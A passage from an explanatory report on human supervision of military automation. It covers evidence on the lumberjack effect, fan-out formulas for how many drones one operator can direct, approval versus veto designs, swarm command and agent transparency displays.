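| Routine performance | 0.509 | 0.0005 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Performance after failure | −0.337 | 0.031 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 0.291 | 0.042 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Subjective workload | −0.242 | 0.056 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | −0.294 | 0.049 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

More automation clearly improved routine performance but tended to worsen performance after a failure. Wickens and his colleagues call this combination the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the effect was fairly well confirmed, but were more cautious about the role of awareness because few studies had measured it.

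The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Researchers may use them if they made the prediction in advance, as Onnasch and colleagues did. But automation could also improve awareness, as Endsley's later experiment suggests. A two-tailed test, which covers both directions, would double the p-values to about 0.06 for performance after failure and 0.10 for awareness. Neither result would be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

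### The boundary between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and colleagues looked for a point at which more automation becomes especially risky. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also selected an action. In those six, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after the automation failed.

For the depot operator, this boundary lies between software that labels an aircraft as hostile and software that also recommends firing. An operator who has to choose the response himself has a reason to think about the aircraft's route and missing beacon signal. Onnasch and colleagues advised that designers who are worried about automation failures should keep operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no point below which automation was free of risk, so they rejected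 the simpler rule that a medium degree of automation is best.

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after the automation failed, with taus of −0.816 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Onnasch and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people recovered worse when the computer carried out the action, not when it chose the action, which suggests a different boundary. The advice to keep operators involved in decisions is reasonable, but the evidence does not establish the point at which automation starts to make recovery worse.

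### Does automation free attention?

Of the 12 studies that measured subjective workload, six found that it fell as automation increased, four found no clear change, and two found that it rose. The average effect just missed statistical significance. Automation can free attention, but designers cannot assume it will, because operators may use the time they save to check the machine.

Eight studies measured both workload and awareness. The table sorts them by what happened as automation increased.

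| Change in workload and awareness | Studies |
|---|---|
| Both fell | 3 |
| Workload fell and awareness rose | 1 |
| Workload stayed the same and awareness fell | 1 |
| Neither changed | 2 |
| Both rose | 1 |

Awareness fell in three of the four studies in which workload fell, as the four-step argument predicts. But these experiments varied the automation, not the workload. Automation may have lowered workload by doing the work and lowered awareness by making people passive, without either change causing the other. The 1995 navigation experiment is the one in which awareness fell while workload stayed the same.

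### Where the spare attention goes

In three of eight studies, people did better on a second task when they had more automation. This suggests that they had moved attention to the second task, but it doesn't show what they stopped watching. The other five studies found no clear difference.

Hart's four-hour drone experiment is more direct evidence. Her participants had little to do, and they were distracted 44% of the time instead of using their spare attention to study the map more closely. However, Hart did not compare them with people doing the same mission by hand, so she could not show that automation caused the distraction.

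Researchers call operators complacent when they monitor automation too little because it has worked well so far. This judgment requires a standard for how much monitoring is enough. If Drone 1 has never lost its link and Drone 3 loses it on every pass, an operator should look at Drone 3 more often. He is complacent about Drone 1 only if he checks it less often than the likelihood and severity of a failure justify. A tester should set the standard before the mission, because afterwards any operator who missed a failure will seem complacent.

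Automation can also draw attention away from its own mistakes. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), a simulated air traffic control study, one aid highlighted aircraft that might conflict, while another provided a higher degree of automation. Participants were worse at noticing that the second aid had failed if the highlighting had failed too. They seem to have relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. When the highlighting kept working, having both aids could help. A depot operator who looks only at aircraft marked in red could similarly miss an attacker that the software failed to mark.

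### Awareness and recovery

Awareness fell in five of the 11 studies that measured it, did not clearly change in four, and rose in two. This is moderate evidence that automation can reduce awareness, but weak evidence that it usually does.

Onnasch and colleagues' definition of awareness creates another problem. They accepted SAGAT scores and SART ratings, but they also counted some mistakes, such as following bad advice from the automation, as signs of low awareness. SART scores partly measure workload, and treating mistakes as signs of low awareness brings back the circularity that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised.

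The evidence that people perform worse after a failure is somewhat stronger. Five of nine studies found this, and only one found an improvement. But the cause may not be lower awareness. In a 2011 experiment by Juliane Reichenbach, Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, more automation improved routine performance and worsened performance after failure, with taus of 1 and −1, the largest possible trade-off on this scale. Neither workload nor awareness changed significantly, though the experiment may have missed a small change.

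Fading skill could also make recovery worse, as Bainbridge argued. Most participants were students who practised briefly before the task, so they had no long-held skill to lose. The experiments may therefore underestimate the danger for crews who supervise a reliable system for years, but they could also overestimate it, because trained crews know their equipment far better than students do.

### Do the results apply to professionals?

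Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have studied automation in nuclear power plants, doubt that the meta-analysis applies to complex jobs. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. One of the four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. The table shows the results.

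| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after failure | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their expertise | −0.816 | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |

These results show almost no sign of the lumberjack effect. In the first study, more automation even made routine performance worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the effect might hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that designers of complex systems should not rely on it.

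Their objection to generalising from students is sound, but the evidence on professionals is sparse and mixed. The table is weak evidence that professionals are immune, because only the study of air traffic controllers has a result for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues also cited the study of airline pilots as an example of the trade-off between routine and failure performance. Its failure result is missing from their table, presumably because the table covers only complete breakdowns of the automation.

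Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether "degree of automation" describes anything real in a working plant. Slides from their later talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), describe an attempt to rank six realistic nuclear plant scenarios by how automated they were. They counted how many automatic devices were active, how long they ran and how often people replaced them. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. A drone that flies itself but waits for permission to fire would be hard to rank for the same reason.

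### The control-room experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning then published what they considered a better test (online in 2019, in print in 2020). They reanalysed a 2002 experiment in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale control-room simulator in Norway. Software guided the crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system. The experiment had four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation. During the scenarios, a valve failed to close.

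Crews with more automation did not handle the failed valve significantly worse. Their awareness scores rose (p = 0.05), which Jamieson and Skraaning described as a large effect, and their workload did not clearly change. The researchers concluded that the results did not support the lumberjack effect at all.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, because the valve had failed but the software guiding the crew had not. Working software could reasonably help a crew deal with a broken valve. A test of the effect would have required the software to give a wrong instruction or stop working.

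They also criticised the awareness measure, in which operators judged how important various plant readings were. An operator might know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, an operator at the depot might know that identification beacons are important but not notice that this aircraft's beacon is silent.

Wickens and colleagues noted in their reply that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine performance with performance after failure. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' answers to questions about out-of-the-loop difficulties did fit the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed those answers too easily.

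Jamieson and Skraaning had defended their methods in the 2018 talk by pointing out that the awareness measure had detected differences between scenarios, and that other experiments in the same laboratory had found expected effects with similar methods. This is a fair answer to the criticism that the methods were generally insensitive, but it doesn't address the more serious objection that the automation never failed.

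Their talk also described a smaller experiment in a French simulator. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the software. The result is another reason not to assume the effect is universal, but it is weak evidence about trained crews.

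The two groups later disagreed more about what counts as a failure than about the data. Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation safety events to argue that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke proposes widening the definition further to cover failures among several people and machines working together.

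A drone crew needs to cope with all of these failures, since a jammed data link, a broken camera or a wrong label can each end a mission. But the lumberjack effect is a prediction about people who lose the help of automation or receive bad help from it. How well a crew copes with a broken camera while its software works perfectly does not test that prediction, so Wickens and colleagues have the better argument about the control-room experiment. They also accepted that whether the effect applies to complex work by professionals remains an open question.

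### What a trained crew should expect

Commanders can expect automation to improve a trained crew's routine work, although even that depends on the design. The crew may respond poorly when the automation fails, and commanders should test for that risk. No experiment in this dispute raised workload alone and showed that awareness improved, so the evidence does not support keeping a crew busy for the sake of its awareness.

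Crews may not notice when their awareness has dropped. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study in which motorists using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand. Motorists lack a military crew's training, but the result is a reason to test crews instead of asking them whether they feel ready.

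Even if lowering workload does reduce awareness, the trade-off can be worth accepting. Suppose automation saves 5 seconds on each routine task but adds 300 seconds whenever it fails. It saves time overall if it fails on fewer than about 1.6% of tasks (5 divided by 305). With one failure in 1,000 tasks, the crew saves 4,995 seconds and loses 300. This calculation works only if lost time is the sole consequence of a failure. It doesn't apply if the extra 300 seconds let a missile hit the depot, because time saved on routine tasks wouldn't make up for that.

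### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving trained crews the same mission with either low or high automation. Half the crews in each group would also have to answer a steady stream of messages. All these crews would see the same information on their screens, but an additional group with high automation would have a display that gave more information about what the automation was doing. Eye trackers would record what the crews watched. The researchers would freeze the simulation and ask what each crew knew. Shortly after the mission resumed, the automation would make a mistake, such as labelling a friendly drone as hostile.

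| Result with high automation | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Awareness falls only in crews that have messages to answer | Spare attention goes to other work |
| Awareness falls whether or not crews have messages | People become passive when the machine decides |
| Awareness improves with the more informative display | The original display left out something important |
| Awareness holds but recovery gets worse | The takeover is difficult or needs more practice |

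More than one explanation could be right, and the size of each effect would show the designer what to fix first.

The main obstacle is the number of crews needed. Each crew can be surprised only once, because after the first failure it will watch for another. Suppose 80% of crews correct the mistake in time with low automation and 60% do so with high automation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 80 crews for each design, and more to test whether the messages changed the effect. One laboratory would struggle to recruit that many, but an air force could collect the data over several years by adding one unannounced failure to the simulator training its crews already do.

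## How many vehicles one operator can direct

Armed forces accept the risks of automation partly because it promises to let one person direct several vehicles. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the estimated number of vehicles one operator can direct at once. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) traces the idea to Olsen and Wood, who asked people to assign goals to simulated search robots. Performance improved with more robots, but the gains diminished beyond about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that the plateau depended heavily on the task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* found no plateau for some tasks.

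Researchers still use fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, describes it as the way to estimate how many drones one person can control. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the times used to calculate it, and the hardest one to measure is how long a drone has a problem before anyone notices.

### From unattended time to a number

Suppose each drone watching the convoy's road can patrol by itself for 60 seconds before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The operator then needs 15 seconds to find out what is wrong, decide what to do and give a new order. Researchers call the 60 seconds "neglect time" (NT) and the 15 seconds "interaction time" (IT).

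While one drone patrols unattended, the operator has 60 seconds for the others. At 15 seconds each, he can help four of them before the first needs him again. Counting the first drone as well gives five:

Fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 60/15 + 1 = 5

Adding up the operator's time gives the same result. Each drone takes 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20% of his time, so five drones, the full fan-out, keep him busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep this operator busy 60% of the time and four would keep him busy 80%, so by that standard he should have three.

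The formula also assumes that no two drones need help at the same time. If drones need help at random times and for varying lengths of time, a standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) gives an average wait of about 19 seconds for each of the five drones, which is longer than the operator takes to help one.

More capable vehicles need less of the operator's time. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of people working with a remote search-and-rescue robot, calculated a fan-out of 2.30 when the robot could plan and 1.66 when it could not. Under the formula, each robot therefore took up about 43% of a person's time with planning and 60% without it. Rounded down to whole robots, the practical limits would be two robots with planning and one without it.

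### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell argued that the original formula leaves out the time a vehicle spends in trouble before the operator attends to it. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost awareness and doesn't know that it needs him. They added both to the formula as waiting time (WT):

Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

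A vehicle also has to wait while the operator works out a solution and sends the order, but interaction time already includes that.

In the convoy example, suppose the operator takes an average of 15 seconds to notice that a drone needs help. Fan-out falls to 60/(15 + 15) + 1, which is 3. The table shows how fan-out changes if a designer then builds a faster menu that cuts interaction time from 15 seconds to 5.

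| | Order takes 15 seconds | Order takes 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Operator notices at once | 5 drones | 13 drones |
| Operator notices 15 seconds late | 3 drones | 4 drones |

With the new menu, the operator can direct 4 drones rather than the predicted 13, because he has to notice a problem before he can use the menu. Even if giving an order took no time, the limit would be 60/15 + 1, or 5. Keeping the slow menu and improving the drones until they could patrol unattended for 120 seconds would also give a limit of 5.

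Quicker orders shorten queues. In the queueing model with five drones, cutting the time it takes to give an order to 5 seconds reduces the average wait in the queue from about 19 seconds to about 2. Quicker orders don't shorten the wait caused by lost awareness, and they could lengthen it if the designer speeds up the menu by removing information about the drones.

The revised formula is also flawed, because it counts some of the operator's work twice when drones queue. It adds a drone's time in the queue to that drone's interaction time. But the drone is waiting because the operator is busy with another drone, and the formula already includes that work as the other drone's interaction time. Adding the time before the operator notices a problem does make sense, because he could have spent that time on it. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit and not a precise prediction,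 but the double counting can put it below the true limit.

Waiting times also depend on the number of vehicles. If a tester measures them with four drones and the formula then gives an answer of ten, that answer is unreliable, because ten drones would produce longer queues and give the operator more chances to overlook something.

### Measuring the waits with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested the revised formula with 12 people, nine of whom were active-duty officers or in officer training. None had flown drones in service. Each supervised four simulated drones that attacked air-defence targets on a schedule. Seven unexpected events required a change of plan in one 30-minute session, and 13 did in the other. Each person used one of four versions of the software, with three people per version.

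| Version | Help from the software |
|---|---|
| Manual | Lists the schedule as text |
| Passive | Draws the schedule as a timeline |
| Active | Adds warnings of busy periods to the timeline and suggests schedule changes |
| Superactive | Adds automatic arming and firing to the timeline, with 30 seconds for a veto |

Waits caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits caused by queues. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Typically, an operator forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger area without trying to redirect it.

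With the times from the busier session, the revised formula gave capacities 36% to 67% lower than the original formula. The reduction was smallest for the superactive version. Automating the attacks had removed much of the operators' work, but they still failed to notice some of the drones that needed them.

The active version was meant to prevent overload, but its users were the most overloaded. It warned them about periods when several drones would need attention at once, so that they could spread the work out. They became fixated on perfecting the schedule and kept asking for attack times to be moved, although solving one conflict sometimes created another. Meanwhile, drones that needed help waited.

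With three people per design, the experiment cannot reliably rank the four designs, and the overall difference between them in waits caused by lost awareness was not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell probably overstate lost awareness, because they recorded it whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. An operator who had seen the problem and was thinking about it without touching the mouse would have counted as unaware. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time to fit an attack lasting hours into 30 minutes. Real crews would have more time to notice each problem and also more time to get bored.

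Other experiments support the main finding that people overlook vehicles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes a 2009 experiment in which people watched video from only two vehicles, a drone and a ground robot, and had to report when a target icon on the map changed position. Their accuracy was very low, particularly if the icon moved while the ground robot was stopping and its status bar was flashing.

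*Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* (McGuire and Monarrez, Naval Postgraduate School, 2021) found that five of six operators violated airspace limits when managing more than one ScanEagle, a small drone. With only six operators, the true rate could be from about 36% to almost 100%, but even 36% would be a serious problem near other aircraft.

One operator can direct more vehicles when each needs little attention. Chen and colleagues report that people redirecting missiles in flight could handle up to 16 before their performance declined, close to the limit of 17 aircraft found in studies of air traffic controllers. A missile flies to its target without help unless the plan changes, so its neglect time is long. Neither figure can be used to estimate how many drones one person could use to search a town.

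### Calling a play

Designers can get around the limit on how many drones an operator can direct individually by letting one order cover several. In delegation by plays, the operator names a tactic, much as a captain calls a play in sport, and sets any constraints. The software then assigns the vehicles and plans their routes.

For the convoy, the operator might choose "watch a road", mark the road on the map, tell the drones to stay high enough for their links to clear the ridge, and require one drone in reserve. He doesn't have to assign Drone 2 to the northern stretch. If Drone 2 runs low on fuel, the software can send the reserve.

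The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of IMPACT, a control station that works this way and lets one person direct air, ground and sea vehicles defending a simulated military base. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes what happens when the operator calls for air surveillance of a building. One program recommends a vehicle based on travel time and fuel, and another finds a route that avoids no-fly zones. A third monitors progress and alerts the operator if the vehicle is going to be late. This alert is meant to shorten the awareness wait, since the operator no longer has to discover the delay himself.

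Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that IMPACT, which they developed, supported "effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles". This is encouraging because Cummings and Mitchell's participants struggled with a third as many vehicles. But "effective" could describe an operator with attention to spare or one who barely kept up, and a buyer would need workload ratings to know which.

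A later study with IMPACT tested its list of tasks. Twelve people worked with a human teammate and 12 with a software one, and each teammate had separate vehicles. Frost and colleagues report average ratings of 4.38 out of 5 for the list's look and feel and 4.42 for how clear it made the next steps. People liked the list, but these ratings don't measure whether it reduced their workload or kept them from missing things.

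Participants complained that they had to open a separate window to see how much of a task was finished, and they wanted that information on the main screen. An operator with many tasks is unlikely to keep opening windows to check on them, so a stalled task could go unnoticed. In response, the designers added a bar under each task that fills as its parts are completed.

When an operator directs plays instead of single drones, the fan-out formula gives the number of plays he can run. If each play needs his attention as often as a single drone did, and he still takes 15 seconds to notice the need and 15 seconds to give an order, he can run three plays. With three drones in each play, he directs nine drones.

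The operator can direct nine drones only while the software can handle problems inside each play. If one drone's camera fails and there is no reserve, he has to deal with that drone individually while the other two plays continue without him. The formula also assumes that vehicles are independent, but the drones in a play share instructions, so a no-fly zone drawn in the wrong place could send all three the wrong way.

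Plays also hand over more of the choosing, which may make people passive, although setting the constraints keeps them partly involved.

### Approval or veto

The software can wait for the operator to approve its plan, which researchers call "management by consent", or go ahead unless the operator vetoes it, which they call "management by exception". In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared both with manual control in an experiment where each person directed one, two or four simulated aircraft against targets.

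Chen and colleagues report that people who had to approve the software's actions hit the most targets per missile and kept their aircraft safest. They also had the highest situation awareness, followed by people with manual control and then people who could only veto the software's actions. However, when the software was right 95% of the time instead of always, approving its suggestions took more effort than having a veto, because people double-checked them.

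Suppose software proposes 100 actions, five of them wrong, and an operator takes 10 seconds to check each proposal and 1 second to click. If he checks them all and must approve the 95 correct ones, he needs 1,095 seconds. With a veto, he clicks only for the five wrong ones and needs 1,005 seconds, about 8% less. He can save much more time by not checking, but then all five wrong actions go ahead.

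Most of the possible reduction in workload therefore comes from giving up control. A designer who reports that a veto lowered workload should also report how many wrong actions the operators stopped.

Ruff and colleagues ran another experiment in 2004 with two or four aircraft, and requiring approval no longer significantly improved performance. Time pressure increased workload for people with a veto but not for people who had to approve, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The participants hardly used the automation, though, so the experiment was a weak test of both designs.

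Chen and colleagues also describe a 2006 paper on supervising four drones. People with a veto over the software were best at perceiving and understanding the situation, but not at anticipating what would happen next. Despite their higher awareness, they let the software attack the wrong targets and destroyed more targets by mistake than people with less automation.

Requiring the operator to approve the automation's plans can also fail. In a 2001 simulator experiment, airline pilots who were short of time often approved plans without noticing conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected. They had the authority to stop it but lacked the time or understanding to use that authority well. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, most pilots preferred approval in normal conditions, but preferred a veto when they were busy or rushed, or when the task was very complex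 or not critical.

The number of vehicles affects the two arrangements differently. Suppose an operator can veto attacks by four drones, and all four announce at the same moment that they will fire in 30 seconds. If he needs 10 seconds to check each one, he finishes the third check just as the time runs out, and the fourth drone fires before he has looked at its target. Thirty seconds would have been ample for one drone. Anyone relying on a veto therefore has to allow enough time for the busiest moment, not just for a single action.

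If the fourth drone had needed the operator's approval, it would have waited. That is the safer failure when an action can't be undone and a delay does little harm. A veto suits actions that the operator can reverse, such as a change of route, and emergencies in which waiting is more dangerous than a mistake. The same drone can use both rules. Requiring approval for everything will overload the operator with trivial requests, while relying on a veto for everything will let important actions go ahead whenever the operator doesn't respond in time.

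### Directing a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme took delegation much further by having people command swarms, groups of robots that an operator directs mainly as a whole. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) evaluated one team's swarm at the programme's final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The team ran missions with real vehicles, simulated ones or both, and the commander's interface treated the two kinds alike.

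The original formula shows why nobody could supervise such a swarm robot by robot. If each interaction takes 15 seconds and there is no waiting, each of 100 robots would have to run unattended for 99 × 15 seconds, or almost 25 minutes. The commander therefore has to give orders to groups and leave most individual problems to the software. He may have situational control over the mission but usually not over any one robot.

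Adams and colleagues concluded that one person could deploy the swarm and achieve the mission's goals. They used an algorithm to estimate the commanders' overall workload from several contributing factors, which could reveal more than a single rating.

The evaluation covered only two commanders, both team members trained to use the swarm. It shows that such people can do the job, which was uncertain before the exercise, but it can't show how many ordinary soldiers could do it or how much training they would need. The simulated vehicles may also have made the job easier if they broke down less often than real ones.

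Adding robots to a swarm can increase people's effort even when they interact with only part of it. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found the task harder as the number of active robots rose, particularly during longer interactions, and they also became more emotionally aroused. The results suggest that a designer could make the task feel easier by deactivating some of the robots, but this would leave fewer available for the mission.

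### When the swarm changes size

Drones crash, run out of fuel and join other missions, so the number an operator directs may soon change. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested 34 members of the public, recruited online, to see how such changes affect workload.

The participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and the participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two from one clip to the next. The other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24 that changed by 4 to 16 drones between clips.

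When swarm size changed only slightly between clips, workload ratings depended on the previous clip. After a slightly larger swarm, ratings tended to be the same as or higher than when the size had stayed constant. After a slightly smaller swarm, they were the same or lower. Hunt and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as "workload residue" from the larger swarm and the lower ratings as an "easing-in" effect from gradual increases. They report no significance tests, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

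People may also have stayed close to their last rating. Someone who rated 12 drones as a 5 might also give 10 drones a 5, without being any more tired than if the previous clip had shown 10. This would explain both effects and why they disappeared after large changes, when people had an obvious reason to choose a new number.

Hunt and colleagues predicted that large changes would move workload further from its usual level than small ones, but larger changes moved it less. They still count the result as support for their prediction, arguing that a large change shocks people and wipes out the effect of the previous clip. That explanation is possible, but it isn't what they predicted.

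The accuracy results may matter more. Small changes in swarm size made little difference, but people were less accurate after the swarm grew by eight and more accurate after it shrank by eight. A drone operator who takes over a colleague's vehicles during a mission would face a similar increase. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers add drones gradually and use large reductions to relieve the operator. Gradual additions are a sensible precaution, but there is much less evidence for deliberately removing many drones at once, and the operator might lose track of those that remain.

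The researchers acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring and that real operators spend more of their time assigning tasks and solving new problems. Noticing a missing dot in a short video is also a very different task from noticing a failing drone during a four-hour mission.

### Spoken and written orders

Operators could delegate faster still by giving orders in ordinary language, such as "Watch the road until the convoy is through," instead of choosing a play from a menu and filling in its settings. Such orders mainly shorten interaction time. In the convoy example, cutting the time to give an order from 15 seconds to 5 lets the operator direct one more drone, assuming the operator still notices problems 15 seconds late.

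Orders in ordinary language can also introduce a new kind of error. An order to "watch the road" does not specify which road, how high to fly or what to do if the link fails. The software has to fill in those details, and the operator may not notice a mistake until a drone turns up in the wrong place.

Suppose a spoken order takes 5 seconds and the software misinterprets one order in ten. The operator needs 60 seconds to notice each mistake and 5 more to repeat the order. Errors then add an average of 6.5 seconds per order, which raises the total to 11.5 seconds and eliminates most of the expected saving.

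Now suppose the software draws its interpretation of the order on the map before acting. The operator spends 3 seconds checking it and catches every mistake immediately. If he has to repeat the whole 8-second process one time in ten, an order takes about 8.8 seconds on average. The check saves time by catching errors early, but only if he actually looks at the map.

Speech also competes with whatever else the operator is saying and hearing. Touch would suit a pilot who is busy on the radio, but speech might be better for a platoon leader whose eyes and hands are occupied.

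Cummings and Mitchell's participants used a mouse, so the experiment can't show whether speech would have shortened the waits caused by lost situation awareness. A useful test would compare speech and touch among people directing the same drones with the same automation, measuring workload, awareness, the number of misinterpreted orders and how long each one went unnoticed. A demonstration in which a drone obeys one spoken order provides none of these measurements.

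### How many drones for a fighter pilot

Past proposals for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft range from three to eight drones per pilot. The pilot must also fly a fighter, so he can give the drones only part of his attention. The IMPACT operators and the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell did not have to fly while directing their vehicles, so the number they directed does not transfer directly to fighter pilots.

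Suppose a pilot can spare 40% of his time for the drones, and each order takes 15 seconds. The table shows how long each drone would have to operate unattended, according to the fan-out formula.

| Drones per pilot | If the pilot notices problems at once | If he notices them 15 seconds late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98 seconds | 195 seconds |
| 5 | 173 seconds | 345 seconds |
| 8 | 285 seconds | 570 seconds |

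With eight drones, each gets 5% of the pilot's time. If he notices problems 15 seconds late, a drone takes up 30 seconds of his time whenever it needs help, so it can need help only once every 600 seconds. It has to operate without help for the other 570 seconds, or nine and a half minutes.

A drone holding a patrol pattern far from the enemy might manage that. It is much less certain that one could in air combat, where both sides keep changing what they are doing. The experiment with four simulated drones is a reason for doubt, because its participants left drones waiting even with their full attention available. In IMPACT, one operator directed a dozen vehicles, which suggests that plays might raise the number, but those vehicles were defending a base and the operator was sitting at a control station.

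The 2026 test flights also don't establish how many vehicles one operator can direct. Each F-22 pilot directed a single drone, which is easier to keep track of than several and never has to wait while the pilot attends to another. The flights in which several of the new drones flew in formation mainly demonstrated the software that coordinated them.

Company claims need the same caution. BAE Systems says its helmet will filter data for the pilot but gives no drone-to-pilot ratio. If the helmet works as promised, it could help the pilot notice problems sooner, though it would not increase the time a drone can be left alone. A company that says a pilot can direct eight drones should publish how long the drones ran unattended, how long each order took, how long problems went unnoticed, and what the pilot was doing in his own aircraft at the time.

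Any single ratio will also be wrong for part of the flight. Suppose the pilot in the table can direct eight drones on the way to the target, but then has to defend himself and can spare only 10% of his time for them. Even if each drone can still run unattended for 570 seconds, he can now direct only two. The other six need instructions, given in advance, that remain safe to follow without his attention.

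## Displays that show what the automation is doing and why

A pilot who turns back to his drones after defending his own aircraft has to find out what they have been doing and whether their plans still make sense. If the display shows only their positions, he has to work out the rest himself. A transparent interface shows the automation's state, reasons, plans and uncertainty, which should spare him that work but also gives him more to read.

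Suppose software proposes a route, and an operator needs 20 seconds to work out why it is better than the alternative, or 5 seconds to read a written explanation. The explanation saves him 15 seconds only on proposals he would otherwise have examined. If he would examine one proposal in ten and accept the rest on trust, he spends an average of 2 seconds per proposal without explanations and 5 seconds if he reads them all. Reading every explanation lowers his workload only if he would otherwise examine more than a quarter of the proposals.

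The extra 3 seconds may be worthwhile, because the operator knows the reasons for all ten proposals instead of one. Transparency can therefore increase both awareness and workload.

### One recommendation at three levels

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted Endsley's three levels of awareness into the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, a guide to what a display should show about an agent. An agent here is software that can work out how to reach an objective. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes level 1 as the agent's actions and plans, level 2 as its reasoning and level 3 as the outcomes it predicts. Designers often add the agent's uncertainty to level 3.

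The table applies the model to an uncrewed truck that has to deliver ammunition to an outpost by 15:00.

| Level | What the display adds |
|---|---|
| 1: current state and plan | The truck is loaded and ready. Recommended route: north road |
| 2: reasoning | The north road is 20 minutes faster than the river road. A drone saw no obstacles on either at 11:00 |
| 3: projection and uncertainty | North road: arrival at 14:20, give or take 10 minutes. River road: arrival at 14:40, give or take 10 minutes |

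At 13:30, a patrol reports a new roadblock on the north road. An operator with only level 1 can't tell whether the software has taken the roadblock into account. With level 2, he can see that it hasn't, because its information dates from 11:00. With level 3, he can also see that the river road would still get the ammunition there on time, so he can switch routes.

This works only if the display shows the software's real reasons. Barnes and colleagues note that in IMPACT, the control station for directing vehicles by plays, operators cannot see how the planner reaches its answer, though they can compare its options on fuel and travel time. The comparison helps an operator judge a plan, but if the planner chose the north road because of a factor the comparison leaves out, he could approve the plan for a reason that played no part in the choice.

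### Twenty-four missions with unreliable advice

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with a simplified version of IMPACT. Participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Every participant completed 24 missions: eight with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels, including uncertainty.

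In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong and plan B was the right choice because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. The truck's software was wrong about the roadblock for a similar reason. A participant who always chose plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time.

The experiment distinguished accepting bad advice (misuse) from rejecting good advice (disuse). A single accuracy score can hide an increase in one of these errors. For example, a persuasive explanation might raise the acceptance of good advice from 80% to 95% but lower the rejection of bad advice from 60% to 40%. If five of every eight recommendations were good, the overall score would rise from 72.5% to about 74%, even though operators would accept bad advice more often.

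Participants made fewer errors of both kinds at the two higher levels of transparency, and they trusted the agent more when they had all three. Their response times did not increase, and neither did their workload, which was measured both with ratings and objectively. Mercado and colleagues contrasted this with earlier research, in which performance improved but workload and response times increased.

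This is good evidence that people can use an agent's reasons to catch its mistakes. However, the agent was wrong so often that participants had a constant incentive to check it. The highest level also combined predictions with uncertainty, so the experiment could not show which had helped.

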